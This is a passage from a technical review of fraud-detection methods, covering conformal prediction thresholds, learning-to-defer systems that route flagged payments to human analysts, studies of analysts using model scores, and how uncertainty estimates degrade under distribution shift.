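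The conformal limit also applies to the share of frauds missed, not the money lost, so the missed 10% could include the largest payments. It doesn't limit the number of reviews. In the photograph study, no choice of α brought the share of retakes, the equivalent of reviews, below about 10%. A fraud also counts as covered once it reaches an analyst, who may still approve the payment.

A set with two labels gives the analyst less information than the score it came from. Under the second rule, a payment at 2% and one at 38% both get {fraud, legitimate}, although the analyst would want to see the 38% payment first. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, compare prediction sets with calibrated probabilities and call the link between coverage guarantees and decision makers' goals "murky". A bank that uses conformal thresholds should still show its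 analysts the probability and the payment amount.

### Whether tuned thresholds do as well

Yildirim and Skarga-Bandurova compared class-conditional conformal prediction with thresholds tuned on the same calibration data. They used synthetic photographs that each broke exactly one of the rules they tested. They trained a logistic classifier for each rule on the output of an existing photo checker, and let the system ask for a retake when it was unsure.

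| Method | Compliant cases wrongly flagged | Violations wrongly accepted | Retakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original photo checker | 14.5% | 4.5% | 0% |
| Logistic classifier alone | 4.8% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Chow's rule, tuned | 2.7% | 3.9% | 9.6% |
| Two tuned thresholds | 1.5% | 4.8% | 7.3% |
| Class-conditional conformal | 3.9% | 3.9% | 10.4% |

Most of the improvement came from the classifier. Tuned thresholds raised fewer false flags and led to fewer retakes than the conformal method. The pair of tuned thresholds accepted slightly more violations, but the difference was within the variation between splits.

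The study does not involve payments, and its error rates depend on photographs that break only one rule. Its main conclusion still applies to fraud detection because it follows from how the methods work. With two labels and the usual nonconformity score, the conformal method is a pair of thresholds on the fraud score. Tuning the thresholds directly could have produced the same pair, or one with a lower expected cost. The conformal procedure adds a way of choosing the pair that comes with a limit on missed frauds, stated in advance. A bank that has to show an auditor such a limit may accept some extra reviews to get it, but a bank has little reason to accept them if it wants the lowest expected cost and has enough frauds to calibrate its probabilities.

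The conformal method can flag payments that a score band would miss, but only if its nonconformity score includes something besides the fraud score, as it does in ProtoCP. A bank could add the disagreement between its networks to the nonconformity score, as long as it fixes the formula before looking at the calibration data. It could then run the method with and without disagreement, using the same error limit for each class, and compare the number of reviews. If adding disagreement doesn't reduce the number of reviews, it isn't helping to separate fraud from legitimate payments.

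## Routing flagged cases to analysts

Flagged payments go to an analyst because the model may be wrong about them. This helps only when the analyst is more likely to be right than the model, which isn't always the case. Suppose the model has a 40% chance of being wrong about one payment, and an analyst reading the same records would also have a 40% chance of being wrong. On a second payment, the model has a 20% chance of being wrong, but the analyst has only a 5% chance because she recognises the delivery address from a case last week. A system that ranks payments by the model's uncertainty would send her the first payment ahead of the second, even though her review would reduce the chance of error only on the second.

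Reviewing more cases can make some errors more common. *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026) calculates what happens when analysts check security alerts and catch 90% of the attacks among them. As the share of alerts they review rises from 12% to 100%, the share of harmless events that wrongly lead to action falls from 12.6% to 0.7%. But the share of attacks the whole system stops also falls, from 97.1% to 88.5%, because analysts wrongly dismiss some attacks the software had caught. A bank faces the same trade-off when its analysts review payments that the model would have blocked.

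### The deferral rule

Learning to defer means training a system to decide whether the model or a particular person should handle each case. If all errors cost the same, the best rule compares two kinds of probability for a case with features *x*:

model: *P*(model's decision is right | *x*)

analyst *j*: *P*(analyst *j*'s decision is right | *x*)

Each case goes to the model or analyst most likely to be right about it. Unless accuracy varies between analysts or from case to case for the same analyst, this amounts to using a score band, which flags every case where the model's confidence falls below a fixed level.

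In *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making*, Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues (2022) trace the idea to a 2018 paper by Madras and colleagues, who trained two networks together, one to classify cases and one to decide which to defer to a person. For each case the classifier keeps, the training loss includes the classifier's log loss. For each deferred case, it includes a fixed amount for the person's time, plus 1 if the person got the case wrong. The classifier therefore learns little from cases that will be deferred and specialises in the rest.

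Leitão and colleagues argue that this design doesn't suit fraud teams. Analysts use the model's score as evidence, but the classifier hasn't learned to judge the cases it defers, so its scores for them aren't useful. If analysts are absent, the classifier must decide those cases itself. Training also requires a human decision on every case, although analysts might see only 5% of a merchant's purchases. Some methods for teams require every analyst to decide every case, so nine analysts would get through a ninth as many cases as they would if they divided them. A rule that assigns each case separately will send everything to the best analyst.

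### How DeCCaF assigns a day's alerts

Alves and colleagues designed DeCCaF (deferral under cost and capacity constraints) at Feedzai to deal with these problems. The engineer builds its three parts separately.

1. A classifier estimates the probability that a case is fraud. It trains on all the alerts with known outcomes, whoever will review such cases later, so it can still decide them if analysts are away.

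2. A "human expertise model" estimates the probability that a given analyst will decide a given case correctly. Its inputs are the case's features, the analyst's identity and, where analysts see it, the model's score. Each training example is one past decision by one analyst, so no two analysts have to review the same case. A single model covers the whole team, which lets it use patterns that analysts share when it has few decisions from any one of them.

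3. A solver assigns a whole batch of cases, such as a day's alerts. For each case *i* it chooses one option *a*: approve, refuse or send to a particular analyst. With *A*ᵢₐ equal to 1 for the chosen option and 0 otherwise, it looks for the assignment that maximises

sum over cases and options of *P*(correct | *x*ᵢ, *a*) × *A*ᵢₐ

subject to two conditions. Every case gets exactly one option, and every analyst gets the number of cases she has time for. The second condition can also be an upper limit.

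Planning for the whole batch matters because the best analyst's time is scarce. Suppose two analysts can each take one more case, with these chances of being right:

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | 95% | 90% |
| Case 2 | 90% | 60% |

If a system assigns cases in list order, Ana gets case 1 and Ben gets case 2, and the expected number of correct decisions is 1.55. Giving case 1 to Ben and case 2 to Ana raises it to 1.80, because Ana is better at both cases but Ben is nearly as good as she is on case 1.

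The solver needs the analysts' capacities only when it assigns cases, so a bank can change the rota every day without retraining. Proving that an assignment is the best possible can take a very long time, but Alves and colleagues found no significant improvement from running the solver for more than 60 seconds. A minute is fast enough for account applications or a morning queue, but not for a payment that must clear in milliseconds.

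Alves and colleagues weight each training case by the cost of getting it wrong, in both the classifier and the human expertise model. This leads to the cheapest choice for a single case but is less exact across a batch, because the solver, as they describe it, values a gain in weighted accuracy equally on every case. If a missed fraud costs about 18 times as much as a wrong refusal, a one-point gain on a case with a 50% fraud probability saves about five times as much as on a case with 5%. Multiplying each case's weighted accuracy by the average cost of an error on that case would correct this.

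### Six scenarios with simulated analysts

Alves and colleagues tested DeCCaF on the synthetic bank account applications in BAF. A boosted-tree model trained on the first three months of data raised the alerts. They set its threshold to flag either 5% or 15% of legitimate applications, and tested each setting with three ratios of the cost of a wrong refusal to the cost of a missed fraud: 0.0114, 0.057 and 0.285. At these ratios, one missed fraud costs as much as about 88, 18 and 3.5 wrong refusals, respectively.

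The researchers simulated nine fraud analysts for each of the six scenarios because no large public record of analysts' decisions was available. An analyst's chance of error depended on the application's features and the alert model's score, and the researchers set the average cost of the analysts' errors close to that of the classifier's errors. They randomly assigned earlier alerts to the analysts, which gave about 2,900 past decisions per analyst for training. Each scenario had 25 test runs, which varied this random assignment and the analysts' capacities.

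The table gives the cost per 100 alerts at the 5% alert rate and a cost ratio of 0.057, counting a missed fraud as 1. "One-vs-all" is an earlier method that trains a separate model of each analyst and assigns each case to the highest-scoring analyst who can still take more cases.

| Method | Cost per 100 alerts |
|---|---|
| Refuse every alert | 4.79 |
| Classifier alone | 4.58 |
| Random assignment | 4.0 |
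| One-vs-all | 3.63 |
| DeCCaF | 3.4 |

In their summary, Alves and colleagues report an average cost reduction of 8.4% across the six scenarios but do not name the baseline. Their published averages imply a reduction of about 9% against one-vs-all and 13% against random assignment.

These figures measure how well DeCCaF assigns alerts, not how many alerts need human review. The test required the nine analysts and the classifier to take roughly a tenth of the alerts each, so people reviewed about 90% of them, and the costs exclude the analysts' time. Compared with the classifier alone, DeCCaF saved the equivalent of 1.18 missed frauds for about every 90 reviews. At $4 a review, the savings cover the cost of the reviews only if a missed fraud costs more than about $305.

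In one scenario, the method did about as well as random assignment. At the 5% alert rate and a cost ratio of 0.0114, DeCCaF had a cost of 0.79 and random assignment 0.80, and DeCCaF had the lower cost in only 14 of the 25 runs. The human expertise model had an AUROC below 0.5 at this cost ratio, so it ranked wrong decisions above correct ones more than half the time.

A shortage of examples may be the reason. The simulated analysts in this scenario missed frauds in only 0.3% of their decisions, or about nine times per analyst. Training weighted each missed fraud 88 times as heavily as a wrong refusal, so those nine counted for about as much as the analyst's 880 or so wrong refusals. Nine cases are too few for a model to learn much about which frauds an analyst tends to miss. The ranking was also worse than chance at the 15% alert rate, yet DeCCaF beat random assignment in 22 of 25 runs at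 that rate. Alves and colleagues note that a system can still gain by choosing well which cases to leave to the classifier.

Routing by skill also makes analysts' accuracy harder to compare. If the best analyst gets the hardest cases, her accuracy will fall, and a manager who compares raw accuracy will think she has got worse. Alves and colleagues suggest occasionally giving every analyst randomly chosen cases, which allows a fair comparison and supplies new training data if an analyst's habits change. A bank that has always routed cases by specialism needs these random cases before it starts routing by skill, because its records don't show how analysts do on cases they never receive.

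### FiFAR and its fifty analysts

An earlier benchmark, *FiFAR* (Alves, Sampaio and colleagues, 2023), gave a less favourable result. It added the decisions of 50 simulated analysts to the same BAF applications. Some analysts relied on about a dozen features and others on only a few. Some relied heavily on the model's score, and some were more likely to wrongly refuse older customers. The benchmark's 300 scenarios vary in batch size, the share of cases that people can review, the number of absent analysts and the make-up of the team.

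Flagged cases were assigned to analysts in three ways: at random, one by one in order using a model of each analyst's errors, or by using that model to optimise the assignments for the whole batch. The costs below are totals for the test set, with one missed fraud counted as 1. A fully automatic system had a cost of 918.

| Team | Random | In order | Whole batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 50 analysts | 746–768 | 773–790 | 765–789 |
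| Ordinary analysts only | 731–742 | 757–782 | 773–788 |
| Analysts who lean on the score | 813–816 | 873–905 | 783–810 |
| Analysts who use few features | 752–766 | 738–770 | 737–755 |
| Analysts biased against older customers | 712–736 | 708–726 | 682–714 |

With the full team, random assignment had the lowest cost in every configuration. Optimising assignments across the whole batch did best only when the team consisted of analysts with simpler, more predictable habits. Alves and colleagues suspect that the training data contained too few frauds, caught or missed, to estimate each analyst's errors well. Past alerts were also split among 50 analysts, rather than nine as in DeCCaF, leaving fewer decisions from each, which may help explain why DeCCaF did better.

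With the full team, all three methods were much cheaper than full automation, and the choice between them changed the cost by only a few per cent. The choice mattered more when analysts relied on the score. In that case, going through the cases in order saved at most 5% compared with full automation. A bank with a large team and little data on each member can reasonably start with random assignment, which collects the right data for a routing model and provides a baseline for judging it.

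### When the queue is long

DeCCaF assumes each analyst can review a fixed number of cases per batch. In practice, cases arrive all day, and a fraudulent one that waits too long may cause losses before an analyst reviews it.

Lykouris and Weng simulated their queue-aware rule for social media posts over 500,000 time steps, with staffing alternating between 4,000 steps with nine reviewers and 1,000 steps with two. Measured against a benchmark that allows for limited staff, the loss from fixed admission rules grew roughly in proportion to how long a post stays in circulation, while the loss from the queue-aware rule stayed close to zero. Another rule adjusted admissions to the arrival rates and number of reviewers at every step but ignored the length of the queue. It did much worse than the queue-aware rule, so a staffing forecast does not replace checking how many cases are waiting.

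If a bank keeps separate queues for forty fraud schemes, each can look short while the team as a whole is overloaded. Lykouris and Weng instead group posts that take a similar time to review and measure congestion by group. This would suit fraud cases, which can require anything from a quick call to a cardholder to an investigation of an insurance claim.

Their results apply most directly to frauds that continue until someone acts, such as an account opened with a stolen identity, and less directly to a single card payment, which does all its harm at once. They assume that reviewers never make mistakes, and they list uneven reviewer skill as an open problem. DeCCaF models reviewer skill but does not account for waiting time within a batch, so a bank that wants to account for both would have to combine the two methods.

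### Research since 2025

In May 2025, Feedzai released OpenL2D, a tool for generating simulated analysts, and an updated version of FiFAR (Feedzai, 2025). Alves, Leitão and colleagues say in *A benchmarking framework and dataset for learning to defer in human-AI decision-making* that the cost of collecting expert decisions is the main obstacle to training and testing these systems. Several recent methods try to reduce that cost. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) asks only some of the experts about each training case. *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations* (2025) starts from a handful of past decisions per expert and generates artificial ones to add to them, but its tests used images and ten synthetic experts. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) uses conformal prediction to choose among experts instead of training a deferral model.

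Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026) prove in *When More Experts Hurt* that adding experts can make the classifier itself fit worse, because the system has to learn which expert to rely on as well as how to classify. Their remedy picks one reliable expert for each training case, which makes the task close to deferring to a single person. DeCCaF's classifier avoids this harm because it trains separately, but its model of the analysts still has to learn which of them to rely on. *Optimized Deferral for Imbalanced Settings* (2026) addresses the related tendency for a few experts to receive most of the cases.

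Other work drops the assumption that an analyst's accuracy is constant. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) models a person's accuracy as depending on how many cases they have already handled, and sets lower and upper limits on their workload. In *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts*, Dang, Montreuil and colleagues (2026) allow both the available experts and their reliability to change over time. Their method learns only from the decisions it requests. This is closer to a fraud team's records, which don't show what a second analyst would have decided, but the method still requires knowing whether each requested decision was correct.

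Deng reverses the default by leaving cases with analysts unless recent random audits support automating the range of scores they fall in. This protects a bank against a model that is confidently wrong, but it requires more analysts and does not specify which of them should get a case.

*Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) is unusual in testing deferral on real human answers. It used labels that 2,571 online workers gave to 10,000 small photographs of animals and vehicles. The workers' mistakes were correlated, but labeling photographs has little in common with verifying a cardholder's identity.

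### What happened when analysts saw the score

Two experiments by Feedzai researchers and their colleagues used professional fraud analysts. In both, the same three analysts reviewed past purchases from an online retailer, all with scores in the retailer's review band. They first judged purchases from the transaction record alone, then with the model's score, and then with the score and a list of the six features that had affected it most.

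Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) selected the purchases in *How can I choose an explainer?* so that half were fraudulent. They used 200 for each of the first two stages and 300 for each of three explanation methods. Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* at the band's natural fraud rate of 15%, with 500 purchases per condition. They gave each analyst only purchases she had not seen before and let her pass a purchase to a senior colleague.

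| | 2021, record only | 2021, with score | 2022, record only | 2022, with score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 62% | 51% | 77% | 82% |
| Frauds caught | 36% | 25% | 49% | 49% |
| Legitimate purchases refused | 16% | 20% | 19% | 12% |
| Average time | 60 s | 45 s | 79 s | 51 s |

The score made the analysts faster in both experiments, but less accurate in 2021 and more accurate in 2022. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that the artificial 50% fraud rate clashed with what the analysts were used to, which may be part of the reason. The fraud rate can't have lowered accuracy through arithmetic alone, because the shares of frauds caught and of legitimate purchases refused don't depend on how many frauds are in the sample, and both got worse in 2021. Chance may also have contributed, since neither of those changes was statistically significant and the fall in accuracy had a *p*-value of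 0.08.

Accuracy is a poor measure here. Because 15% of the purchases were fraudulent, approving every purchase would have been right 85% of the time, more often than the analysts were. Amarasinghe and colleagues therefore also measured the share of possible revenue lost through wrong decisions. They counted a missed fraud as a loss of three times the purchase's value and included the future business lost from customers wrongly refused. The analysts lost 9.5% without the score and 8.9% with it, a difference that could be due to chance. If frauds and legitimate purchases had the same average value, approving everything would have lost about 13% and refusing everything 20%. The analysts' reviews therefore reduced losses, but the score mainly saved time.

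Even the time saving is uncertain. Amarasinghe and colleagues assumed that each purchase passed to a senior analyst took an extra ten minutes. The score cut these referrals from 5.9% to 2.2%. That drop would account for 22 of the 28 seconds saved if the averages include the extra time, as the description implies. In both experiments, analysts worked first without the score and then with it, so practice could also have made them faster.

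In the 2022 study, explanations slowed the analysts to between 58 and 67 seconds per case and did not significantly improve any measure of correct decisions. Explanations made of randomly chosen or irrelevant features produced about the same results as real ones. But the analysts became more confident, feeling certain of 12% of their decisions with the record alone, 24% with the score and 27% to 36% with real explanations. A bank that asked its analysts whether a new display was useful could easily adopt one that only raised their confidence.

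Neither experiment reports how often analysts followed the score when it was wrong, which would be the most direct measure of over-reliance. Jesus and colleagues had all three analysts judge some of the same purchases. Pairs of analysts agreed 77% of the time without the score and 63% with it. Agreement should have risen if the analysts were simply following the score, so the drop is evidence that they weren't, but it is weak evidence because they shared only about 25 purchases per stage.

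Analysts' error rates also affect how wide the review band should be. Analysts who saw the score in 2022 still missed half the frauds and refused 12% of legitimate purchases. With these error rates, the band for the $200 payment in the earlier cost example would shrink from 2–80% to about 6–11%. The rates come from three people at one retailer and may not apply to other fraud teams, and analysts who phone the customer should do better. But a bank that assumes its reviewers are nearly perfect may be sending them far too many cases.

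### The evidence that fraud teams could collect

The analysts saw no separate uncertainty estimate or prediction set in either experiment. The score itself conveyed some uncertainty, since every purchase was in the middle band. But the experiments didn't test whether telling analysts that five networks had disagreed about a purchase would improve their decisions or only make them trust the score less.

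The routing methods also lack evidence from working fraud teams. The DeCCaF and FiFAR results come entirely from simulated analysts, so they can't show that learned routing reduces losses when real people do the reviewing. Zeimarani and colleagues assumed a median review time of six minutes because they found no public source for one, and they warn that all their results on team size depend on it. The analysts in the retail experiments averaged around a minute, for a task that may have been much simpler.

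Before involving analysts, a bank can check whether a new display contains useful information. *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations* (2023) revisits the retail experiment with simulated users to test whether the explanations held predictive information that the analysts had failed to use. For an uncertainty display, an engineer could train one model on the record and score, and a second on the same inputs plus ensemble disagreement. If the second model predicts fraud no better than the first, analysts have little to gain from seeing the disagreement.

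If the uncertainty estimate predicts better, the bank can randomly show or hide it on each flagged case, so that practice affects both conditions equally. The bank should record the analyst's decision, the time taken and how often the analyst agreed with the model when it was wrong. Detecting a rise in the share of frauds caught from 49% to 59%, with an 80% chance of success, requires about 390 frauds in each condition. At a 15% fraud rate, each condition needs about 2,600 cases, which would take about 37 hours to review at 51 seconds each. Analysts would have reviewed these cases anyway because they come from the ordinary queue.

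## Whether uncertainty estimates hold up when fraud changes

Every uncertainty estimate described so far is based on past cases, so flags that catch the model's mistakes in one quarter may miss them in the next. How badly they fail depends on whether the fraud rate, the mix of payments or the characteristics of fraudulent payments have changed.

### When only the fraud rate changes

Suppose a breach at a large retailer raises the share of fraudulent payments from 0.2% to 0.6%, while fraudulent and legitimate payments each look the same as before. Bayes' rule then gives an exact correction. The odds that a payment is fraudulent equal the overall odds of fraud, multiplied by how much more common the payment's features are among frauds than among legitimate payments. That multiplier hasn't changed, so only the overall odds need replacing. With *π* for the old base rate and *π*′ for the new one,

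new odds = old odds × [*π*′/(1 − *π*′)] / [*π*/(1 − *π*)]

The factor here is 0.00604/0.00200, or about 3.01. A calibrated score of 0.10 corresponds to odds of 0.111. Multiplying those odds by 3.01 gives 0.335, which converts back to a probability of 0.335/1.335, or about 0.25. The undersampling formula applies the same rule to a change that the engineers made themselves.

A bank that keeps using the old scores will misapply its cost rule. With a $200 loss and a $4 review by a perfect analyst, the bank should review payments whose fraud probability is between 2% and 80%. Those payments now have uncorrected scores between 0.67% and 57%. The bank therefore approves payments scored between 0.67% and 2% that an analyst should see, and pays to review payments scored between 57% and 80% that it should block.

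Like the undersampling correction, this correction changes how much the networks appear to disagree. Two networks that scored a payment 1% and 3% before the correction score it 2.9% and 8.5% afterwards. The variance between their scores is almost eight times as large, so a bank has to reset any fixed threshold on variance.

To apply the formula, the bank needs the new fraud rate before the disputes arrive. It can estimate the rate from the share of payments that raise an alert:

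*π*′ = (alert share − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate)

In the running example, recall is 80% and the false-positive rate is 0.1%. If alerts rise from 0.26% to 0.58% of payments, the formula gives a fraud rate of 0.6%. But this holds only if recall and the false-positive rate have stayed the same. Alerts would also reach 0.58% if fraud stayed at 0.2% and a holiday season raised the false-positive rate to 0.42%. Tripling the odds of fraud on every payment would then be a mistake, and the alert count alone isn't enough to distinguish the two situations.

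### When the mix of payments changes

A model can be well calibrated overall because its errors on different groups cancel out. Suppose it predicts an average fraud rate of 0.2% for both regular and occasional online shoppers, but the true rates are 0.18% and 0.58%. If 5% of payments come from occasional shoppers, the overall rate is 0.2%, which matches the prediction. If a lockdown raises their share to 40% and neither group becomes riskier, the overall rate rises to 0.34% while the model still predicts 0.2%.

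Disagreement between networks is most likely to help here, because the bank has few examples of the group that has grown, but it is still not dependable. Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026) explain in *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* that common networks extrapolate along straight lines outside their training data, and that the members of an ensemble may diverge there or continue in the same direction.

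Tree models, by contrast, return the same prediction for any value beyond the largest in their training data. Lawal and colleagues trained several tree methods on the heating needs of buildings with windows covering up to 25% of the relevant area, then tested them at 40%. Two of the methods predicted 22.8 units of heat on average, the value they had learned at 25%, while the true average was 25.4. Ranges meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so only 2% to 4% of the time. A boosted-tree fraud model has the same limitation. If the largest transfer in its training data was €20,000, it would score a €90,000 transfer the same as a €20,000 one that was otherwise identical, and several such models would probably agree with one another.

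### When fraud imitates legitimate behaviour

In the scams that now dominate European credit-transfer fraud, the real customer sends the money from a familiar device with the correct password. If a bank's training data come from before these scams spread, nearly every transfer in them with those features was legitimate, so training pushes all five networks towards low scores for such transfers. The networks start from different random weights but learn from the same records, so they might give a scam transfer similarly low scores, such as 0.3%, 0.4%, 0.4%, 0.4% and 0.5%.

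If 10% of such transfers are now fraudulent, all five scores are far too low. Their average is 0.4%, so predictive entropy is only 0.04 bits, and the epistemic part is close to zero. Training on another million old transfers would bring the scores even closer together. Simeone and Romano note that mutual information measures epistemic uncertainty meaningfully only if the assumed prior and likelihood are well specified. Here, every member of the ensemble learned its likelihood before the scams began, so they are all wrong about them.

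Novelty detectors also fail when the customer makes the fraudulent transfer. The device, the password and perhaps the amount are familiar, so the transfer lies close to the training data. If fraudulent transfers have the same features as legitimate ones, no calculation on those features can separate them. The bank then needs confirmed outcomes or a new kind of information, such as whether the customer was on the phone while making the transfer.

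Fraudsters often imitate legitimate behaviour imperfectly, so models that use different evidence may avoid making the same error. *ChequeMark* (2026), a system for detecting fraud in business cheque deposits, combines a model trained on labelled fraud with models that look for unusual cases and for suspicious links between accounts. In a stress test that raised the share of clients with accounts younger than 18 months from 5.6% to 20.7%, the combined system's performance fell more gradually than that of its component models. The test measured detection after the mix of clients changed, so it doesn't show that disagreement between the models would have identified the errors.

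### A fraud test in time order

The Elliptic Bitcoin data allow a direct test, because fraud in them changed abruptly. Maganti (2026), in *When Graph Structure Becomes a Liability*, trained models on the first 34 time steps, each about two weeks long, and tested them on the last 15. Among labelled transactions, 11.6% of those in the training period were illicit, against 0.3% at the lowest point of the test period. This table follows one graph network, GraphSAGE:

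| Time step | Illicit share | Illicit transactions caught |
|---|---|---|
| 35 | 13.6% | 83% |
| 38 | 14.7% | 58% |
| 42 | 11.1% | 36% |
| 43 | 1.8% | 6% |
| 46 | 0.3% | 1% |
| 49 | 11.8% | 4% |

Temperature scaling made almost no difference to calibration. The network's expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.284 to 0.282, and for three other graph models it changed by at most 0.002. Maganti attributes this to the fall in the illicit share. Temperature scaling cannot correct for such a fall because it leaves a score of 0.5 unchanged. If the share drops from 11.6% to 0.3% and nothing else changes, a score of 0.5 should become 0.022.

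Judging by the table, the illicit transactions themselves must also have changed. The network caught 83% of them at step 35 but 4% at step 49, even though the illicit share was back at its training level by then. The share can't explain the drop anyway, because recall at a fixed threshold depends only on how the model scores frauds, not on how many there are.

Average precision, which measures how well a model ranks illicit transactions at the top, also fell, from 0.483 in steps 35 to 42 to 0.031 in steps 43 to 49. About 3.7% of the labelled transactions in the later steps were illicit, so a random ordering would have scored about 0.037. Correcting for the fraud rate could not have improved the ranking, because it keeps the transactions in the same order.

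Maganti's main evidence that the features stayed stable is that a measure of distance between each test period and the training data barely changed. But that measure covers all transactions, most of them legitimate, so a change confined to the illicit ones could easily go undetected. A bank that monitors the overall distribution of its payments could miss such a change for the same reason.

The results by time step seem to come from a weaker version of the network than the best one in the study. Still, Maganti found that the average performance over ten random starts collapsed after step 42 for every type of model, including a random forest. Ten networks with different random starts amount to a deep ensemble. Since their average performance was poor, combining their predictions would probably not have prevented the collapse. The averages don't show whether the networks disagreed about the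 transactions they missed, and a flagging system would need that disagreement.

*Leakage Safe Graph Features for Interpretable Fraud Detection in Temporal Transaction Networks* reaches a more favourable conclusion about recalibration, using the same data and also splitting it by time. Its random forest had an average precision of about 0.54 on later transactions, and recalibration made the risk scores more reliable. Random forests are often poorly calibrated even before fraud changes, especially when one class is rare, so a slightly outdated recalibration map may still improve them, though it can't do much for a model that no longer detects fraud.

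### What Ovadia and colleagues found on images and adverts

Most of the evidence on how uncertainty methods compare when data changes comes from outside fraud detection. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues ran the first large comparison in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019). They trained networks on ordinary data, then tested them on increasingly altered data. For two image collections, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, they applied 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur, at five strengths.

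Their advert data, from the company Criteo, are much closer to payment records. They contain 37 million examples with 13 numerical and 26 categorical columns, and the task is to predict whether a person clicks. The researchers replaced categorical values at random, to imitate the way that codes appear and disappear over time. In a bank, new merchants and device models would have a similar effect. The table gives the median result across the altered versions of each dataset:

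| Method | ECE, CIFAR-10 | ECE, ImageNet | ECE, adverts | Log loss, adverts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.127 | 0.102 | 0.097 | 0.788 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.072 | 0.113 | 0.829 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.034 | 0.043 | 0.085 | 0.577 |
| Ensemble of ten networks | 0.037 | 0.032 | 0.100 | 0.552 |

On images, ensembles were the best method overall, and their advantage was largest under strong distortion. For the worst quarter of the CIFAR-10 versions, the expected calibration error was at least 0.110 with the ensemble, 0.174 with dropout and 0.180 with temperature scaling. Networks with twice as many filters were no better calibrated than the originals, so the ensemble's advantage doesn't come simply from its size. Five members were enough for most of the gain.

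The advert results are less encouraging for a bank. The ensemble's ECE was slightly worse than a single network's, and temperature scaling made calibration worse than leaving the scores alone. The ensemble had a much better log loss, because the ordinary network made many confident errors. However, about 25% of the examples were clicks, and the ensemble did barely better than predicting 25% every time, which would give a log loss of about 0.56. The ordinary network did far worse than that.

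Methods that treat only the last layer as uncertain are attractive during authorisation because they need little computation, but they did poorly. On CIFAR-10, the two versions tested had median ECEs of 0.135 and 0.136, worse than the ordinary network. A full variational network did best on shifted handwritten digits but had an ECE of 0.254 on the advert data. Ovadia and colleagues also found that most methods remained confident on images completely unlike the training data, so high confidence did not show that an input was familiar.

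The advert test leaves out the hardest part of fraud detection, which is that fraudsters can try variations until one gets past the model. Doing so selects for cases with low scores, whereas the test's random replacements only destroy information.

### What later studies add

*Temporal Distribution Shift in Real-World Pharmaceutical Data* (2025) studied natural shifts in laboratory tests of candidate drugs, ordered by date. Ensembles and a Bayesian network were the best calibrated when the shift was small, and ensembles did best when it was larger. Platt scaling and a related method worked less well the more the new compounds differed from those used for calibration. Results from one point in a test's history were a poor guide to results at another, so a bank that compares methods on a single quarter could also be misled.

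*Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 encoders, which are pretrained networks that turn an image into a list of features, on satellite images with simulated cloud, sensor noise and motion blur. A simple classifier was trained on top of each encoder. Medium cloud reduced average accuracy from 84% to 34%. For the encoders pretrained on satellite or aerial imagery, the mean expected calibration error (ECE) under medium cloud was 0.400 before temperature scaling and 0.403 after it.

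Ensembles helped only partly. For one encoder, the ensemble lowered the ECE by 0.026 under medium cloud but raised it by 0.027 under the heaviest cloud. All five members used the same frozen encoder and differed only in the final classifier, so they shared any errors in the encoder's features. The study is therefore a weak test of fully separate networks, but it gives reason for caution to a bank that wants to save money by retraining only the last layer of one fraud network.

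Lehmann and colleagues also tested the simplest form of flagging, which sends the 10% of cases with the lowest confidence to a person. On clean images, this raised accuracy on the remaining cases. The gain shrank to nothing as the corruption became severe, because many of the errors had high confidence. A Gaussian-process classifier roughly halved the ECE under severe cloud but tripled it on clean images, from 0.036 to 0.108. For a bank, that would mean worse probabilities on ordinary days and better ones when fraud changes sharply.

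The engineering benchmark by Lawal and colleagues compares more methods, on tables instead of images. Each of its 12 methods gives a range that should contain the true number 95% of the time. In the "partial shift" tests, the new cases come more often from one end of the data. In the "hard shift" tests, they fall outside the training range or come from conditions that the training data did not include, such as a new type of engine fault. The table shows how often the ranges contained the truth, averaged over seven datasets:

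| Method | No shift | Partial shift | Hard shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 96% | 91% | 60% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 96% | 93% | 65% |
| Boosted trees predicting a range | 81% | 81% | 48% |
| Ordinary conformal prediction | 96% | 89% | 48% |
| Gaussian process with conformal step | 96% | 94% | 75% |

Under hard shift, the 11 methods that always gave an answer averaged between 40% and 75%. Their order changed so much between datasets that a statistical test found no consistent ranking (*p* = 0.63), although with seven datasets it could have missed a moderate difference. Improvements from tuning the methods on the training data carried over to ordinary test data and to partial shift, but had almost no correlation (0.04) with improvements under hard shift.

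Under hard shift, the deep ensemble's ranges were much too narrow, but they were still wider where its errors were larger, with a typical rank correlation of 0.65. For the two tree methods that predict a range directly, the correlation was 0.22 to 0.23. An ensemble may therefore still rank payments usefully for review when its uncertainty estimates are no longer accurate. This is another reason to review a fixed number of the most uncertain payments instead of every payment above a fixed level of disagreement. However, the ensemble's correlation comes from predicting physical quantities, and it can't be expected to hold for fraud that the networks confidently misclassify.

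### How shift weakens a conformal limit

Conformal prediction requires exchangeability, which each kind of shift affects differently. If only the fraud rate changes, a class-conditional limit on the share of frauds missed still holds, but the number missed can rise. Under a 10% limit, an increase in the fraud rate from 0.2% to 0.6% triples the number of missed frauds from 200 to 600 in a million payments.

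A new tactic breaks the limit itself. In the earlier example with cut-offs at 0.01 and 0.40, 10% of calibration frauds scored below 0.01 and the bank approved them. Suppose that 30% of next month's frauds are scams of a new type, and 60% of those score below 0.01. The share of frauds approved becomes

0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 60% = 25%

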